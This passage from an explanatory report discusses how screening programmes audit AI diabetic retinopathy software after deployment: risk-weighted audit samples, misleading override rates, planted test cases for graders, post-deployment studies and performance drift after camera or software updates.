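Even a large audit will rarely turn up missed proliferative disease. About 1% of London visits had a final grade of R3, and EyeArt missed 0.6% of those at its main threshold. At these rates, a 10% audit would find roughly one such miss for every 170,000 people screened. A useful extra check is to review the earlier photographs of everyone later found to have proliferative disease. This also covers people outside the audit sample, but it finds misses a year or two after they happen.

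A risk-weighted sample takes more image sets from groups where misses are more likely, such as people with scores just below the threshold, poor eyesight or photographs from a new camera. Suppose 1,250 of the 7,250 cleared people scored just below the threshold, and that group includes 35 of the 50 misses. The programme could use its 725 readings on 375 of those people and 350 of the other 6,000. It would expect to find about 11 missed cases, compared with five from a simple random sample of the same size.

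The estimate of total misses improves much less, as its uncertainty range narrows by only about 15%. Each missed case found among the 6,000 represents about 17 people, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. The programme must apply these weights when it calculates the miss rate. If it divided 11 by 725, the AI's miss rate would appear more than twice as high as it is. The programme should always draw some of the sample at random from all cleared people, because its guess about where misses occur may be wrong.

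### Why a low override rate can mislead

In the example, a careful grader rejects 64% of the AI's flags. If that rate fell to 40%, the AI might have improved, raising about 600 false alerts instead of 1,800 and leaving about 30 false referrals. Or the AI might be unchanged and the graders might be accepting its flags too readily, leaving about 750 false referrals. The flag rate would help distinguish the two, because it would fall to about 16% if the AI had improved and stay at 27.5% if only the graders had changed.

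For all-clears, there is no similar way to tell whether a fall in overturned results comes from a better AI or less accurate auditors. If auditors overturn one of 725 all-clears instead of five, the AI's sensitivity may have risen to 99%, or the auditors may be missing four in five of the cases the AI missed. The flag rate would be about 28% either way.

Overall agreement is even less informative. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that 33 users of a Moscow system sent 8,406 responses and disagreed with the AI in 20.8% of them. That figure can't show who was right, or whether the radiologists were rejecting flags or all-clears.

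Planted test cases can show whether graders are still checking images carefully. The programme slips image sets into the ordinary queue after experts have agreed on the correct answers. Some should show disease that the AI actually missed, and others should be false alerts it actually raised. A low override rate is reassuring if graders still find the planted disease, but if they miss it, they have probably stopped looking carefully.

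A few planted cases are not enough to judge one grader. By the 3/n rule, a grader who finds disease in all 30 planted sets could still be missing up to 10% of such cases, so programmes will usually have to pool results across graders or over many months. Graders should know that the queue includes planted cases, and the software must keep those results out of patients' records.

Planted cases work best when they are rare. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that compared two software versions with human readers, using quality-assurance test sets from the NHS breast programme. It warns that readers may recall more women than usual because these test sets contain so many cancers. A formal test can therefore measure readers' skill but reveal little about how attentive they are during routine work.

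### A post-deployment study in India

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a system called ARDA after it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter from 2019 to mid-2023, they drew a random sample of photographs from both flagged and cleared patients. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph. The analysis covers 4,537 patients, photographed at 45 sites with three makes of camera.

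ARDA's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0%, and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 patients with this level of disease as having only moderate retinopathy. Because the programme also refers people with moderate retinopathy, all 146 went to a specialist, and the researchers report a clinically important miss rate of 0%.

By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the miss rate for severe or proliferative disease is about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with such disease. At a 2% miss rate, it would also have missed about 450 others. Among the wider group of 398 patients with sight-threatening disease, which includes macular oedema, the miss rate was 3.7%, or about 15 people.

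Poor photographs were a bigger problem. ARDA rejected 20.9% of images, while the ophthalmologists found 13.1% too poor to grade for retinopathy. Among people over 60, ARDA rejected 32.5%. The programme refers anyone with an ungradable eye, which means many older people see a specialist because of a bad photograph.

The study provides reassuring evidence of ARDA's average performance, but not of its stability over time. Only about eight patients a quarter had severe or proliferative disease, too few to reveal a temporary fall in sensitivity. The researchers also excluded photographs on which the three graders could not agree, and these may be hard for the AI too. The team included staff of Google and Verily, the companies behind the software. Despite these limitations, more suppliers should publish this kind of check, as Brant and colleagues recommend.

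### New cameras, populations and software versions

Screening software can perform poorly on photographs unlike those used to develop it. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a Zeiss product developed on images of dilated eyes. Field workers in India went house to house with a handheld camera and photographed 11,199 people without dilating their pupils. The software detected only 62.7% of referable disease, and 29.6% of its flags for referable disease were correct. Accuracy under local conditions also varies widely between products. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, also from India, sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%.

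The clearest examples of change over time come from breast screening. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that AI recall rates roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, although the AI itself had not changed. According to their accepted manuscript, a new threshold lowered the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, the AI would have recalled 91.4% of the cancers found by screening.

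*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem in a London trial run. Researchers set the AI's thresholds on mammograms from around 2016 and ran it silently at two services in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

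The AI still separated cancers from normal breasts about as well as before, so the threshold was the problem and changing it was sensible. But the researchers made the change mainly because of recall rates, and the whole trial run included only 73 cancers. Rates also varied so much from week to week that a gradual drift would have been hard to spot.

An update to the AI can improve some results and worsen others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but also to 31.4% of examinations that had led to false positives, up from 25.2%. Eleven cancers lost their top score with the newer version. In a programme like MASAI, where examinations with the top score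 get a second reader, those 11 women would have had one reader instead of two.

A retinal programme can run the same test before it accepts an update. It keeps a fixed collection of local images, runs the old and new versions of the AI on it, and has experts re-grade the sets on which the result changed. A fixed collection can't show the effect of a new camera, so the programme could photograph some patients with both the old and new cameras and compare the AI's answers. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, compared one general threshold with separate thresholds for three machines, and the programme could do the same for its cameras.

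### The UK's proposed in-service evaluation

The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers want an in-service evaluation to report results by centre, age, sex and ethnicity. They also want it to measure how often the software fails, how long patients wait for results, how many people go on to examination and treatment, and whether clinicians and patients accept the change.

Macdonald and colleagues compare the larger audit sample with the extra checks that programmes already make on trainees and on graders who fall below the quality standard. In the example, a 30% audit would bring the total to 4,925 readings. A 50% audit would bring it to 6,375, which would still save more than a third of the 10,000 first readings. A programme could start at 50% and reduce the share once it has enough data.

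The reviewers plan to analyse the disagreements sent to arbitration, but this could miss some of the graders' errors. In the pathway that Macdonald and colleagues sketch for AI as the primary grader, arbitration covers only people whom the AI cleared but the second grader thinks have referable disease. If the AI flags a patient and the second grader disagrees, the patient returns to routine screening. The evaluation would therefore need to have another reader check a sample of these rejected flags to find any that were correct.

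To measure the AI's effect on the next grader, the evaluation needs a record of how that person graded before the AI was introduced. Macdonald and colleagues describe silent trials, in which the AI runs alongside the graders and nobody acts on its results. A silent trial would give a baseline for grading accuracy and speed, and show whether the AI works with the programme's existing software. Centres could then switch to the AI one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge trial). Comparing them with centres still waiting would show whether referrals were changing for some other reason.

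Costs should include software, integration, audits, training and hospital visits as well as grading time. According to Macdonald and colleagues, an earlier UK analysis measured the cost of each correct screening result. By that measure, correctly clearing a healthy person counts as much as finding proliferative disease. A new analysis should count the harm from each kind of error.

Suppliers update most systems regularly, so the reviewers suggest that the programme should monitor updates more closely than the rules require of manufacturers. The contract should require suppliers to give notice of every new version and let the programme keep the old one until it has finished testing the new one.

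### When to change the threshold, restore human reading or stop

*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review on diabetic kidney disease, recommends setting limits in advance and, when a limit is crossed, trying simple recalibration first and retraining later if necessary. The responses below apply that idea to retinal screening, but the details are a matter of judgement.

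| Finding | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate jumps after a camera change | Check the photographs and re-grade a local sample | Set a separate threshold for that camera |
| Flag rate and confirmed disease both rise | Keep the threshold and add grading time | Plan for a permanently larger workload |
| Audit misses reach the alarm number | Restore full human reading where misses cluster, and enlarge the audit elsewhere | Lower the threshold, or restore full reading everywhere |
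| AI clears a case of proliferative disease | Have experts review the images and search for similar ones | Restore full reading for that kind of image |
| Graders miss planted disease | Shorten sessions and retrain | Add a second reader |
| A new version goes live untested | Return to the old version | Have people read every image until testing is complete |

When flags increase, a programme short of graders should check how much more disease it would miss before raising the threshold, because the extra flags may be correct.

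Changing the threshold works when the AI still gives diseased eyes higher scores than healthy ones, as it did with cancers in London. If no threshold keeps both misses and false alerts within the limits set before launch, the programme should stop using the AI.

Restoring human reading protects only the people screened afterwards. In a programme screening 10,000 people a year, if sensitivity had been 90% for six months before anyone noticed, the AI would have cleared about 3,650 people, including 50 with referable disease. Re-reading all their images would take about 73 readings for each missed person. If misses cluster just below the threshold, as in the risk-weighted example, the programme could start with the 630 or so people who scored there. This would find about 35 of the 50, with about 18 readings for each person found.
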